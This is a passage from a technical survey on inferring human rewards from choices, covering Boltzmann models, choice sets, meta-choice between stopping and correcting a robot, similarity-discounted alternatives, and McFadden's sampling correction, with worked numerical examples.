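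Language models may have a poor sense of which words a speaker would choose, which depends on what else the speaker could have said. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) examined why models interpret exaggerated and rounded prices differently from people. The models' knowledge of what things cost and how people feel about prices didn't explain the gap, so the study then tested whether a poor sense of speakers' word choices did.

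Another response is to do without a set of alternative utterances. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines spoken corrections with pushes. A language model receives the words, the change in features that the push caused, the robot's current weights and a description of the scene. It estimates how far the speaker wants each weight to move and how confident the robot should be in that estimate. The robot treats the estimate as a noisy measurement of the true change, so it doesn't need to calculate how likely the sentence was compared with others. If an owner said "not into the water", such a robot would probably lower the weight on water and leave the goal unchanged. Any inference from what the owner didn't say would have to come from the language model, whose alternatives nobody can inspect.

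### Learning from the next message

People often correct chatbots by sending another message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models on these messages without listing anything else the user could have written. The model recomputes the probability of each word in its earlier answer, this time given the user's next message. Training then reinforces the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. When a user asks for a more direct answer, for example, the filler becomes less likely and the answer itself more likely.

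The user's alternatives still have an effect. If the model updated its probabilities perfectly, Bayes' rule would give

P(answer | message) / P(answer) = P(message | answer) / P(message)

The right-hand side is the probability of this message after this answer, divided by its average probability over all the answers the model might have given. Both probabilities depend on what else users tend to write, which the model learned from its training text. "Thanks" is evidence that an answer was good only if unhappy users would have written something else. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method maximises the user's hidden reward, but only under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses their messages.

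The main test started with about 20,000 real conversations and excluded the 6,000 or so in which the user never wrote again, so silence did not count as evidence. Training on the remaining 14,000 raised all five benchmark scores of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller version of the model gained more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard maths and coding questions. The users had been talking to older OpenAI models, so their complaints were about those models' answers rather than the answers of the model being trained.

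### Learning from edits

Some users correct the text themselves. Suppose an assistant drafts an email with the wrong date and a stiff tone, and the user fixes only the date and sends it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to learn from such an edit, each based on a different assumption about what else the user could have done.

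| How the learner treats the edited email | What the user could have written instead | What the learner infers about the tone |
|---|---|---|
| As an example to copy | Any text at all | The user wanted it stiff |
| As preferable to the draft | The original draft | Nothing |
| As a cost that grows with the number of changes | The learner compares no alternatives | Nothing specific, but the draft was nearly right |

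The first method repeats the mistake that robots make with the joystick user, because it assumes that users wanted no more changes than they made the effort to make. Misra and colleagues recommend the preference method for cases where users improve a text only partly. They prove that each method has strengths that depend on the users and the data, and suggest training a separate model with each method. While the assistant is in use, an algorithm shifts towards the model whose drafts need the fewest changes. In two writing tasks with simulated users, combining the methods worked better than relying on one.

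A learner that counts changes can't distinguish a satisfied user from one in a hurry if neither makes any, because the count is zero for both. Simulated users may not expose this weakness.

Misra and colleagues justify the preference method by assuming that users obey a "balance equation". Suppose an ideal assistant would be three times as likely to write version B as version A. Then a user who sees A must be three times as likely to change it to B as a user who sees B is to change it to A. The preferences then follow the two-option Boltzmann rule. Lazy users can satisfy the equation if they are equally lazy in both directions.

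Users often delete text more readily than they add it, because deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing one takes several minutes. Suppose an email is equally good with or without a closing paragraph, and the assistant produces both versions equally often. If users delete the paragraph 30% of the time when it's there and add it 5% of the time when it isn't, 86% of the edits will shorten the email. A learner that assumes users add and delete equally readily will conclude that they prefer the shorter version. The edit distance that Misra and colleagues use in their experiments can't correct for this, since it counts a deleted word the same as an added one.

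*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) also pairs each original note with a support worker's edited version. Some edits reflect the worker's personal taste or the needs of a particular case, so a language model and human reviewers compare the two versions and keep only the pairs in which the edit clearly improved the note. This removes many misleading pairs, but it can't identify faults that workers saw and left alone, because those notes have no edited version.

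## Choosing between stopping, correcting and speaking

An owner who sees a robot heading for lava may be able to press the off switch, push the robot onto another path or tell it where to go. Whichever they choose, they pass over the other two. Jeon and colleagues point out that pressing the switch means something different if the owner could also have corrected the robot's path than if the switch was the only way to step in. They call choosing a type of feedback "meta-choice" and treat it as one more implicit choice that a robot can learn from.

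### A kind of feedback, then an option within it

In their model, the person first picks a kind of feedback and then an option of that kind. Both stages are Boltzmann choices. In the first, a separate coefficient β₀ describes how well the person selects among the kinds. In the second, each kind i has its own choice set Cᵢ, grounding ψᵢ and coefficient βᵢ.

The first stage also needs a grounding, since a kind of feedback isn't a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues ground each kind in what the person would probably do with it. Its value is the average reward of the options the person might pick in the second stage:

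Vᵢ = Σ P(c | r, Cᵢ) · r(ψᵢ(c))

The probability of selecting kind i is then

P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀Vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀Vⱼ)

and the probability of a particular act a of that kind is

P(a | r) = P(kind i | r) × P(a | r, Cᵢ)

If β₀ is zero, the person selects each kind of feedback equally often, regardless of what they want. The selection is then no evidence of that, so the robot learns only from the second stage.

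### Lava with and without a way round

Jeon and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a goal and a patch of lava. A simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one of the two layouts, every corrected path crossed the lava, while in the other the person could correct the robot safely.

The earlier lava example shows what the extra stage adds. The robot plans to cross the lava to a goal worth 5, and β is 0.5 at both stages. When the owner had only the switch, pressing it raised the probability of "lava costs 10" from 0.50 to 0.92. Suppose the owner could also have corrected the robot's path, but only to other paths that cross the lava to the goal.

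If the lava carries a penalty of 10, the corrections are worth −5. The switch is worth −0.38 on average, because an owner who selects it would then press "off" 92% of the time and otherwise let the robot carry on. The owner selects the switch with probability 0.91. If the lava is harmless, the corrections are worth 5 and the switch 4.62, and the owner selects the switch with probability 0.45. Multiplying each selection probability by the probability of then pressing "off" gives 0.84 if the lava carries the penalty and 0.03 if it is harmless, so the posterior probability of the penalty rises to 0.96.

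Now suppose the robot knows that lava carries a penalty of 10 but not whether the goal is worth 5 or nothing. The owner can push it onto a path round the lava or a path through it, and chooses the path round. Both paths end at the goal, so the goal's value doesn't affect this choice, and a robot that considers only this second stage leaves the probability that the goal is worth 5 at 0.50. The first stage, where the owner chooses between correcting the robot and switching it off, does provide evidence about the goal. An owner who wants the goal corrects the robot with probability 0.93, because switching it off would leave it stranded. An owner who doesn't care about the goal corrects it half the time, because both options are worth the same to them. The correction therefore raises the probability that the goal is worth 5 to 0.65. Even if the owner always chose the better option when there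 was one, the probability couldn't rise above 0.67, because an indifferent owner would still correct half the time.

The simulation gave the same result. After a press in the first layout, the learner that used both stages was more confident that lava was bad than one that ignored the first stage. After a correction in the second layout, it learned more about how important the goal was. It also had lower regret in environments it hadn't seen. The two learners did equally well when β₀ was zero, and the gap between them grew as β₀ increased.

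Jeon and colleagues tested the learner under favourable conditions, because they simulated the people with the same two-stage equation that the learner used and gave the learner the correct β₀. The experiment shows how much a selection could reveal if people select in this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

### A person who selects at random

Jeon and colleagues also gave the learner the wrong β₀, trying values from 0 to 10 and averaging over 50 random reward functions. When the simulated person selected at random, assuming deliberate selection pushed the learner's beliefs far from what they should have been, and regret was high. When the person's β₀ was 2.5, 5 or 7.5, a wrong value distorted the beliefs only slightly. The right β₀ didn't always give the lowest regret. They attribute this to the person's β₀ also determining how often the learner receives each kind of feedback. They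 advise against assuming deliberate selection for people who are poor at selecting.

In the layout with the safe correction, random selection can badly mislead a robot that treats the choice as deliberate. Suppose an owner who wants the goal picks the switch by coin toss and presses "off". The posterior for "the goal is worth 5" should be 0.48, but a robot that assumes a β₀ of 0.5 puts it at 0.11, and one that assumes a β₀ of 2 puts it below 0.0001. The opposite mistake is milder. If the owner chose the switch on purpose, a robot that ignores the selection misses some evidence and stays at 0.48 when it could have moved to 0.11, but it doesn't learn anything false.

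A robot might compare situations to detect whether a person chooses the type of feedback at random. If the person corrects it just as often when every possible correction leads into lava as when one is safe, they probably aren't choosing with the result in mind.

### Why separate likelihoods can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the probabilities of several acts, as described earlier, assumes that the acts are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues consider that reasonable during training, when a researcher asks for demonstrations and later for comparisons, because the person has only one kind of act to consider at a time. If the person can use any kind at any time, the product leaves out the probability that they would choose each act's kind, P(kind i | r), which depends on what they want.

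Ignoring the person's choice between stopping, correcting and speaking wastes information, but the acts still point towards the right reward on average if the model of each kind of act is correct. Treating two acts as independent when they have the same cause is a worse error. Suppose the owner shouts "stop" while hitting the switch. A robot that counts these as independent choices, each with the same two alternatives, raises the probability of "lava costs 10" to 0.99. If the owner made only one decision, the probability should still be 0.92. Also, if the owner has misjudged the robot's path, both acts will be wrong.

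One act can also be a reaction to another. An owner may push a robot arm, see it swing back to its old course, and then switch it off because pushing didn't work. The two-stage formula doesn't cover this, since it describes one act at a time.

Meta-choice is also limited to feedback that people give on purpose. A robot may infer from a pristine carpet that people avoid walking on it, but those people were not choosing between keeping the carpet clean and pressing a switch.

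### Effort, reach and unknown options

The NeurIPS reviewer who objected that the model leaves out effort noted that some kinds of feedback take more effort than others, and that the easiest kind depends on the task. For example, demonstrating is easier for driving, but judging is easier for flying a helicopter. Jeon and colleagues replied that a robot choosing what to ask for could weigh the expected information against the user's effort, or keep that effort within a set limit. They added that β may also differ between kinds of feedback, which affects how informative each kind is.

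That answers the objection for a robot that chooses the questions. When the person chooses, their effort also changes what the choice means. Jeon and colleagues note that people may avoid a difficult kind unless it is particularly informative. Effort is easy to add to the example with the safe correction, by subtracting the extra effort of correcting from the value of that kind:

| Extra effort of correcting, compared with pressing the switch | Posterior for "the goal is worth 5" after a safe correction | After a press |
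|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 2 units | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 6 units | 0.90 | 0.36 |

If the owner is across the room with the switch in their hand, a press is weaker evidence about the goal, because walking over to push the robot may not have seemed worth the effort. An owner who does walk over probably cares a good deal about the goal. A robot that can't detect where its owner was standing can't determine how strong the evidence is. The same problem arises when an owner speaks because both hands are full, or types because the phone is already out.

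The differences in effort can be large. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), physical demand averaged 3.8 for 12 people who compared options and 31.7 for another 12 who guided a robot by hand. These figures leave out mental effort, which might narrow the gap.

A person may also not know that a kind of feedback exists. If the owner has never been told that the robot learns from pushes, the switch was their only option, and the posterior after a press should be 0.48. A robot that assumes they could have corrected it with no extra effort calculates 0.11 instead, and less than 0.01 after three presses. The robot's choice set is wrong at a higher level here, because it includes a kind of feedback the owner didn't know they could give.

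The robot can guard against misreading the presses by allowing for the possibility that the owner doesn't know about pushes. If it gives the owner a 50% chance of knowing, the posterior is 0.40 after one press and 0.42 after three. The repeated presses hardly change its estimate of the goal, because they are also evidence that the owner doesn't know pushing is an option. Telling the owner about pushes would be simpler, although an owner who has heard about them may still not think of them in an emergency.

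### A separate beta for each kind

People are also better at some kinds of feedback than others. Suppose a clumsy demonstration and a careful comparison disagree about whether a person wants a feature, and each is a choice between two options that differ by one unit of that feature. If the learner uses a β of 1 for both, they cancel out, leaving a probability of 0.50 that the person wants the feature. If the right values are 0.1 for the demonstration and 10 for the comparison, the learner should be more than 99.9% sure that the comparison is right.

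*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* examines how these β values affect a robot that chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. The robot uses β both to predict which question will be most informative and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose questions was particularly important there. In another simulation, the default was too high for every kind of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable. The values used to interpret the answers had a significant effect in that case.

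A common rule of thumb is to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later. This order worked best in Jeon and colleagues' experiment, but their simulated people never made mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are error-prone, even if β is the same for both. A person who demonstrates by choosing almost at random from every possible path will probably pick one that reveals little, whereas a robot asking for a comparison can select two paths whose comparison is bound to be useful.

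Seven people then took part in a study, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and compared it with a β of 1 on the fifth. Fitting β helped with demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The study did not account for the time and mental effort each kind takes.

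The β for each kind of feedback also affects the first stage of meta-choice. In the example with the safe correction, suppose β is only 0.1 for pushes. An owner this clumsy might push the robot into the lava by mistake, so they have less reason to push unless they want the goal. A push that goes round the lava then raises the probability that the goal is worth 5 to 0.79 instead of 0.65.

### Recent experiments with several kinds

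In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the researchers or an algorithm decided how much of each kind of feedback the learner received. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains a separate reward model on each of six simulated kinds of feedback and averages the models' predictions. The average did as well as the best single kind in one simulated running task, but no better than a typical single kind in a walking task.

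Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops by multiplying their likelihoods. They state that the observations are independent given the reward. This is safe in their simulations, where they fix the amount of each kind of feedback in advance, but if real users chose which kind to give, the method would not account for that choice.

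Using all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best performance in four of six environments, partly because it meant more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, while mixtures still did as well or better in the continuous-control tasks.

They also tested a learner that was wrong about one kind of feedback. In two of the grid worlds, corrupting the comparisons, ratings or stops left the combined learner with at least 90% of its performance. Making the demonstrations noisier than the learner assumed cut performance to 38% in one world and 50% in the other. The learner had only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so a single act with an inflated β can outweigh hundreds of others.

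Larian and colleagues come closer to deliberate selection. Their teaching algorithm is given the true reward and picks the environments and pieces of feedback that together rule out as many wrong rewards as possible. In held-out test environments, the learner's regret was zero or close to it, and lower than when the same number of pieces were picked at random. The learner benefits from the better feedback, but it uses only the inequalities that each piece implies. It infers nothing from the teacher's selection of those pieces, although a learner given the teacher's selection method might be able to.

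None of these experiments treats a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give as evidence about the reward. A reviewer suggested in 2020 testing how well the framework predicts that choice, and Ngui and colleagues plan a user study that would observe one example, the choice between moving a robot and moving the objects around it. To test meta-choice, researchers would also have to record which options each participant knew about and how much effort each option took. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a participant who cared about the arm's motion from one who pushed the arm because the laptop was out of reach.

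## How the alternatives are counted and sampled

Suppose a robot is learning whether its owner prefers to pass a table on the left or on the right. The left has one narrow gap, while the right has room for many nearly identical paths. The Boltzmann model gives weight to every option on its list, including paths that differ by a centimetre. Two learners with the same description of the room can therefore reach different conclusions about what the owner wants if one lists a single path on the right and the other lists 99.

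If all the paths are equally good, the learner with the short list expects the owner to go left half the time, and the learner with the long list expects it one time in 100. Now suppose the owner likes one side better by one unit of reward, the learners start with even odds on which side, and β is 1:

| Paths listed on the right | Probability of going left if all paths are equally good | Posterior for "prefers left" after the owner goes left | Posterior for "prefers right" after the owner goes right |
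|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

With the long list, going left is strong evidence because it was so unlikely, but going right is almost no evidence because each right-hand path is one of 99 equally good ones.

Over many trips, the learners can disagree about which side the owner prefers. If the owner goes left on 20% of trips, the learner with the short list infers that the right is better by 1.4 units. The learner with the long list infers that the left is better by 3.2 units, because under that list an owner with no preference would go left on only 1% of trips.

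### Red buses and blue buses

The fault was already present in Luce's choice rule, from mathematical psychology. The rule gives each option a positive desirability and makes the probability of choosing it equal to its share of the total desirability. If desirability is the exponential of reward, this is the Boltzmann rule. Under Luce's rule, the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Adding an option therefore lowers the probability of every existing option by the same proportion.

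Debreu objected to this in 1960, as *Debreu's choice model* recounts, and economists now illustrate his argument with buses. In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire supposes that a car and a bus take equally long, so a traveller picks each with probability 1/2. If the model lists red and blue buses as separate options, the probability of taking the car falls to 1/3. But the colour of a bus gives no one a reason to switch from the car. With 99 colours of bus, the probability of taking the car would be 0.01, the same as for the robot's left-hand path.

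Sentences have the same problem. In the water example, listing ten wordings of "stay where you are" instead of one raises the posterior for "wants the goal" from 0.73 to 0.86, and listing ten wordings of "not into the water" lowers it to 0.55.

When a robot learns from pushes, what it infers depends on how finely it divides them. Suppose an owner can leave the robot's arm alone or push it up to 10 centimetres to the right, and every push would be equally good. The owner leaves it alone half the time. If the robot lists only one push, it infers that the owner is indifferent between pushing the arm and leaving it alone. If it lists pushes in one-centimetre steps, it infers that leaving the arm alone is better by 2.3 units. With one-millimetre steps, the difference rises to 4.6 units.

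An evenly spaced list of pushes depends on what is divided evenly, such as the joint angles or the distance the hand moves. Jeon and colleagues define pushes as displacements of the robot's joints. If an arm has two 30-centimetre segments, bending a straight elbow by 20 degrees brings the hand in by less than a centimetre, while bending it from 90 to 110 degrees brings it in by 8. A list in steps of one degree therefore puts 20 pushes into that first centimetre.

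How the alternatives are counted can change the result even when people compare them explicitly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) uses the voting-theory idea of clones, which are options that compare alike with every other option. In its example, a group chooses between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant. Suppose 55 people out of 100 prefer the Indian one, and the group uses the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. The Indian restaurant wins by 55 to 45. If the organiser lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately, and everybody slightly prefers upstairs to downstairs, upstairs beats the Indian restaurant by 145 to 110.

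The paper notes that restaurants rarely have clones, but two answers from a chatbot are often very close to each other. It adds that some standard ways of training language models on people's preferences implicitly use the Borda count. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a clone should leave the whole learned reward function unchanged, which is stricter than voting theory's requirement that the winner stay the same.

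### Discounting similar paths

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a repair for robots. They start from a rule by the economist Gul and co-workers, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. Treating a path's features as its attribute makes paths with identical features count as one option and share its probability. Bobu and colleagues then soften "identical" to "similar":

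p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

The numerator is the usual exponential of the reward. The function s measures how similar another path ξ′ is to ξ, so the integral in the denominator measures how crowded the space around ξ is. In the table example, each of the 99 right-hand paths has about 99 neighbours, counting itself, so it gets 1/99 of its former weight. The left path has no neighbour but itself, so it keeps its full weight. The probability of going left returns to 0.50, and both posteriors return to 0.73.

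To test this on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 77 who passed an attention check. Forty saw one good path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% chose left. The other 37 saw the same two paths and two more on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < .05) but not from the LESS one (p = .4).

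The evidence is weaker than those tests suggest. They treat the 23% as exact, although it comes from 40 people's choices. If the comparison allows for chance variation in both groups, the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction is about .08. Bobu and colleagues also set the crowding values by hand (1 for the left path and 3 for each path on the right), so the study tested the idea of discounting but not their formula for similarity.

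They then ran simulations in a grid world with two objects, using eight reward functions and 150 random sets of demonstrations for each. Some simulated people followed the Boltzmann model and others followed LESS. The robot learned best when it assumed the same model its teacher followed (p < .001 in both cases). The Boltzmann learner learned too little from demonstrations in crowded regions and too much from those in sparse ones, as in the 99-path row of the table. In one case this error helped because the demonstrations in the sparse region happened to point to the right reward, but if they had pointed to a wrong one, the learner would have been confident in the wrong reward.

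### What counts as similar

For s, Bobu and colleagues use a bell curve, (1/(σ√2π)) exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the features of two paths. The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two paths can be and still count as similar, and the repair works only if σ is neither too small nor too large. Suppose the left path is one unit from the 99 right-hand paths, which lie very close together. With a σ of 0.25, the probability of going left is 0.49. It falls to 0.16 with a σ of 0.4 and to 0.02 with a σ of 1, because the left path increasingly counts as similar to the others. A σ much smaller than the gaps between the right-hand paths gives 0.01, because each path again counts as a separate option.

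Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically by finding the value that makes a sample of paths most probable under the density estimate. The formula as printed has no maximum, because it includes each path's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. The usual remedy is to leave each path out of the sum that estimates its own density.

The choice of features matters as much as the bandwidth. If the robot measures only path length and distance from the table, a left path and its mirror image on the right have identical features. All 100 paths then have similar features, and LESS again gives the left path a probability of 0.01. The robot therefore needs a feature that records which side the path takes, even if the owner's reward doesn't depend on it. When Bobu and colleagues hid two such features from the simulated robot, it still learned better with LESS than with the Boltzmann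 model from people whose choices followed LESS. They are cautious about this result because, in the worst case, a hidden feature could make every option look distinct to the person, who would then behave much as the Boltzmann model predicts. They also suggest comparing whole trajectories instead of features.

Economists instead estimate similarity from the choices themselves. *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden, 1978) derives the nested logit model, in which n equally good options of one kind count as n^k options. The exponent k is 1 if people treat the options as entirely separate and 0 if they treat them as one. McFadden cites a study by Lerman of where people in Washington, D.C. chose to live, which estimated k at 0.49 for homes in the same census tract, so 99 similar homes count as about 10.

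The same calculation for the 77 workers gives a k of 0.26, so the three right-hand paths counted as about 1.3 options. The margin of error includes both 0 and 1. LESS assumes in effect that near copies have a k of 0, and the Boltzmann model assumes 1. People's actual k may well be somewhere in between, and it may differ between paths, sentences and pushes.

### When the full set is too large to sum

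So far, the alternatives have formed a list the learner could count. For a real robot arm, the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is an integral over every possible trajectory, which *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the main computational challenge of this kind of learning. Jeon and colleagues list the usual ways around this: approximating the reward near the demonstration with a quadratic function, using Laplace's method, or sampling trajectories.

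The first two methods consider only paths close to a single path, rather than the full set of alternatives. For a push, Laplace's method left the robot's own plan as the only alternative. If the owner passes the table on the left, a quadratic curve fitted around that path covers slightly wider and narrower left turns but ignores the 99 paths on the right. The learner therefore doesn't count those paths too heavily, but it also can't learn which side the owner prefers.

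If the learner adds up exponentials over a sample of alternatives, that sample becomes the assumed set, whatever the programmer believes the person could have done. Bobu and colleagues tested how much the inferred reward depends on the sample. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm to carry a coffee mug close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. For each demonstration, the robot inferred the reward ten times, using a different random sample of alternatives each time, and the researchers measured how far the ten posteriors disagreed. They repeated this with samples of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 paths.

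In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model with up to 100 paths, but the two did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar advantage, but in the third task the models differed significantly only with 1,000 paths. When the robot combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that at least one of the 12 demonstrations usually falls in a sparse region and dominates the Boltzmann result each time. The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

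### McFadden's result

McFadden was studying how people choose a home in a city with far too many homes to list. He showed that if people choose by the Boltzmann rule, a researcher can still estimate their preferences correctly from a small sample of the alternatives.

Let C be the full set and D the subset, which the researcher draws after seeing the choice. Let π(D|i) be the probability of drawing D when the person chose option i. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person chose i, given that the researcher drew D, is

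P(i | D) = π(D|i) P(i | C) / Σ π(D|j) P(j | C)

where the sum runs over the options j in D. Every P(j | C) has the same denominator, the enormous sum over the full set, so it cancels. Writing V for β times the reward leaves

P(i | D) = exp(Vᵢ + ln π(D|i)) / Σ exp(Vⱼ + ln π(D|j))

The researcher estimates the preferences by maximising the product of these probabilities over many observed choices. As the number of choices grows, the estimate converges on the true preferences, even if each D contains only two options.

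McFadden's first condition, positive conditioning, is that the researcher could have drawn the same set D whichever of its options the person had chosen. A stronger condition, uniform conditioning, is that D was equally likely in each case. The terms ln π(D|j) are then equal and cancel, so the ordinary Boltzmann formula works on the sample without correction. A fixed list satisfies uniform conditioning if the researcher discards choices that aren't on it. So does a set made of the chosen option and others drawn at random with equal probability.

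Many natural schemes don't. Suppose the owner in the table example follows the Boltzmann model and has no preference, so takes each of the 100 paths equally often. To balance the comparisons, a programmer always pairs the chosen path with a random one from the other side. If the chosen path is on the left, each right-hand path has a 1/99 chance of being its partner, but if the chosen path is on the right, its partner is always the left path. A learner that ignores this difference sees the owner reject the left path in 99 pairs out of 100 and infers that it is worse by 4.6 units. McFadden's correction subtracts ln 99 (also 4.6) from the left path's value in the formula. The estimated difference is then zero, which is correct.

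McFadden notes that an uncorrected estimate can still be satisfactory if the model has a separate constant for each group of options, because the constants absorb the error. This would help the robot little, because the constant for "left" is what it has to learn.

The guarantee also holds only if the Boltzmann model is correct for the full set. Guevara and Ben-Akiva point out that this assumption easily fails for large sets, because neighbouring homes are similar in ways the data don't record. If the owner treats the right-hand paths as a single option and goes left half the time, the learner gets the right answer from the uncorrected pairs, but with the correction it infers that the left is better by 4.6 units. A learner that samples alternatives must therefore first decide how to count similar ones.

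A result that holds over many observations may not help a robot that has only a few. In the one-feature example, the full set of −1, 0 and +1 left the probability of "wanted" at 0.50 after the person chose 0. If the robot samples only one of the two alternatives, its estimate will be 0.73 or 0.27, depending on which it draws. These errors cancel over many choices, but a robot that has received only one push has to act on one of these wrong estimates.

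### Why an unavailable option is a different error

Leaving out an option the person had does no lasting harm, because the relative odds of the remaining options don't depend on it. Adding an option the person never had can do lasting harm, because the learner includes the exponential of its reward in the sum over options. That term should be zero, since the person had no chance of choosing the option, however good it was.

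Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, show that the correction this would require is the logarithm of the probability that a person offered everything in the assumed set would choose something from the actual one. A learner can calculate McFadden's correction because it drew the sample itself, but it can't calculate this one without knowing the actual set and the person's preferences. The error is largest when the person would have liked the unavailable options best.

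Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 shoppers, who each made ten choices among up to five products, to measure the error from counting products that a shopper couldn't choose. When 30% of the shoppers were missing one product and the model was fitted as if they had all five, the estimated weight on the only feature was 26% too low. When the same shoppers were missing three products, it was 57% too low. Allowing for differences in taste between shoppers didn't remove the error.

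Crawford and colleagues also tried building each shopper's set from products the shopper had bought at some time, since those must have been available. When 30% of shoppers were missing a product, three versions of this method were off by 0.6% to 1.2%.

Two of the three had a flaw, which *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) explains. A shopper who buys product 1 and then product 2 could presumably have bought either one both times, so the original method listed four possible sequences. But if the shopper had bought product 1 twice, the method would have listed only that sequence. Buying product 1 twice could therefore never have produced the four-sequence set, even though the set includes that choice, and this breaks McFadden's condition. The corrected set contains only "1 then 2" and "2 then 1". The flawed sets had done no worse in the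 simulations, so breaking the condition doesn't always harm the results, but the flawed sets come with no guarantee.

### Do reward learners meet the conditions?

A robot meets the uniform condition if it samples trajectories from the full set with equal probability and then adds the demonstration. Few programmers would want to sample this way for a robot arm, because most random joint movements are useless and the sample would rarely include a plausible alternative to the demonstration.

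Freedman and colleagues draw their alternatives from a collection of paths that are each optimal under at least one reward function. Such a collection also meets the condition if it is a fixed list and the robot ignores demonstrations that aren't on it. But a clumsy person will often demonstrate a path that isn't optimal under any reward function. If the robot adds that path to the list after seeing it, the condition fails, because the robot would not have used the new list after any other demonstration.

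Importance sampling comes closest to McFadden's correction. The learner draws N trajectories from a sampler that produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ), and estimates the full sum, Z, by

Z ≈ (1/N) Σ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this correction to learn rewards for cooperative driving. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the estimate is unbiased if the sampler can produce every trajectory, a condition that is the counterpart of positive conditioning. Dividing by q also restores the weight of duplicates. If one path passes the table on one side and 99 pass it on the other, the weighted count is still one against 99, even when the sampler tries both sides equally often.

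An estimate of Z can be right on average and still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the left path is worth 10 and the 99 others are worth nothing, so that Z is about 22,000. A uniform sample of ten paths misses the left one about nine times out of ten, which gives an estimate of 100, and otherwise gives about 220,000. Guided cost learning, a widely used method, reduces this problem by training the sampler to favour paths that score well under the current reward. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) warns that the estimate can still vary greatly if the sampler misses good trajectories, and describes a version that mixes the demonstrations into the sampling distribution. With that change the method is sound in principle, but every estimate needs enough draws from a sampler that covers the good paths, whereas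 McFadden's method needs only enough choices.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) leaves out the division by q. Its sum contains the demonstration and a set of sampled trajectories, each with a weight that shrinks as its cost under the current estimate rises. These weights are the exponentials from the Boltzmann formula, split into two factors so that the learner can take a step. They don't correct for how the sampler chose the trajectories, so the kinds it produced more often count for more.

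McFadden's guarantee doesn't cover learners that build alternatives from the person's act, such as altered copies of a joystick user's demonstration or noisy variants of a corrected path, because they aren't sampling from a known set. Building alternatives this way is a new assumption about what the person could have done, and it has to be defended as one.

The other methods have a more basic weakness because they sample from the trajectories the robot can execute, while McFadden's result requires every sampled option to have been open to the person. For the joystick user who can't keep a cup level, even a perfect sampler will still produce level paths, and drawing more samples won't reduce the error.

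## Experiments with a wrong choice set

In the supermarket example, a shopper notices only the flashy, expensive pack of peanuts and buys it. Suppose they would have preferred the cheaper pack by one unit of reward, and a robot initially gives each pack a 0.50 probability of being the one they prefer. With a β of 1, if the robot assumes the shopper compared both packs, it gives their real preference a probability of 0.27 after one purchase and less than 0.01 after five. If it correctly assumes they noticed only the expensive pack, the probability stays at 0.50 however often they buy it.

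Freedman and colleagues use the shopper example to introduce simulations that measure how a wrong choice set changes what a robot does. They find that the damage depends on how the assumed set differs from the actual one, and especially on whether the person could have chosen the best option.

### Five kinds of wrong set

An assumed set can leave out some of the things the person could have done, add things they couldn't have done, or do both. Freedman and colleagues also ask whether the best option across the two sets, judged by the person's true reward, was available to the person. Together these distinctions give five classes rather than six, because if the assumed set only leaves things out, the best option must have been available to the person.

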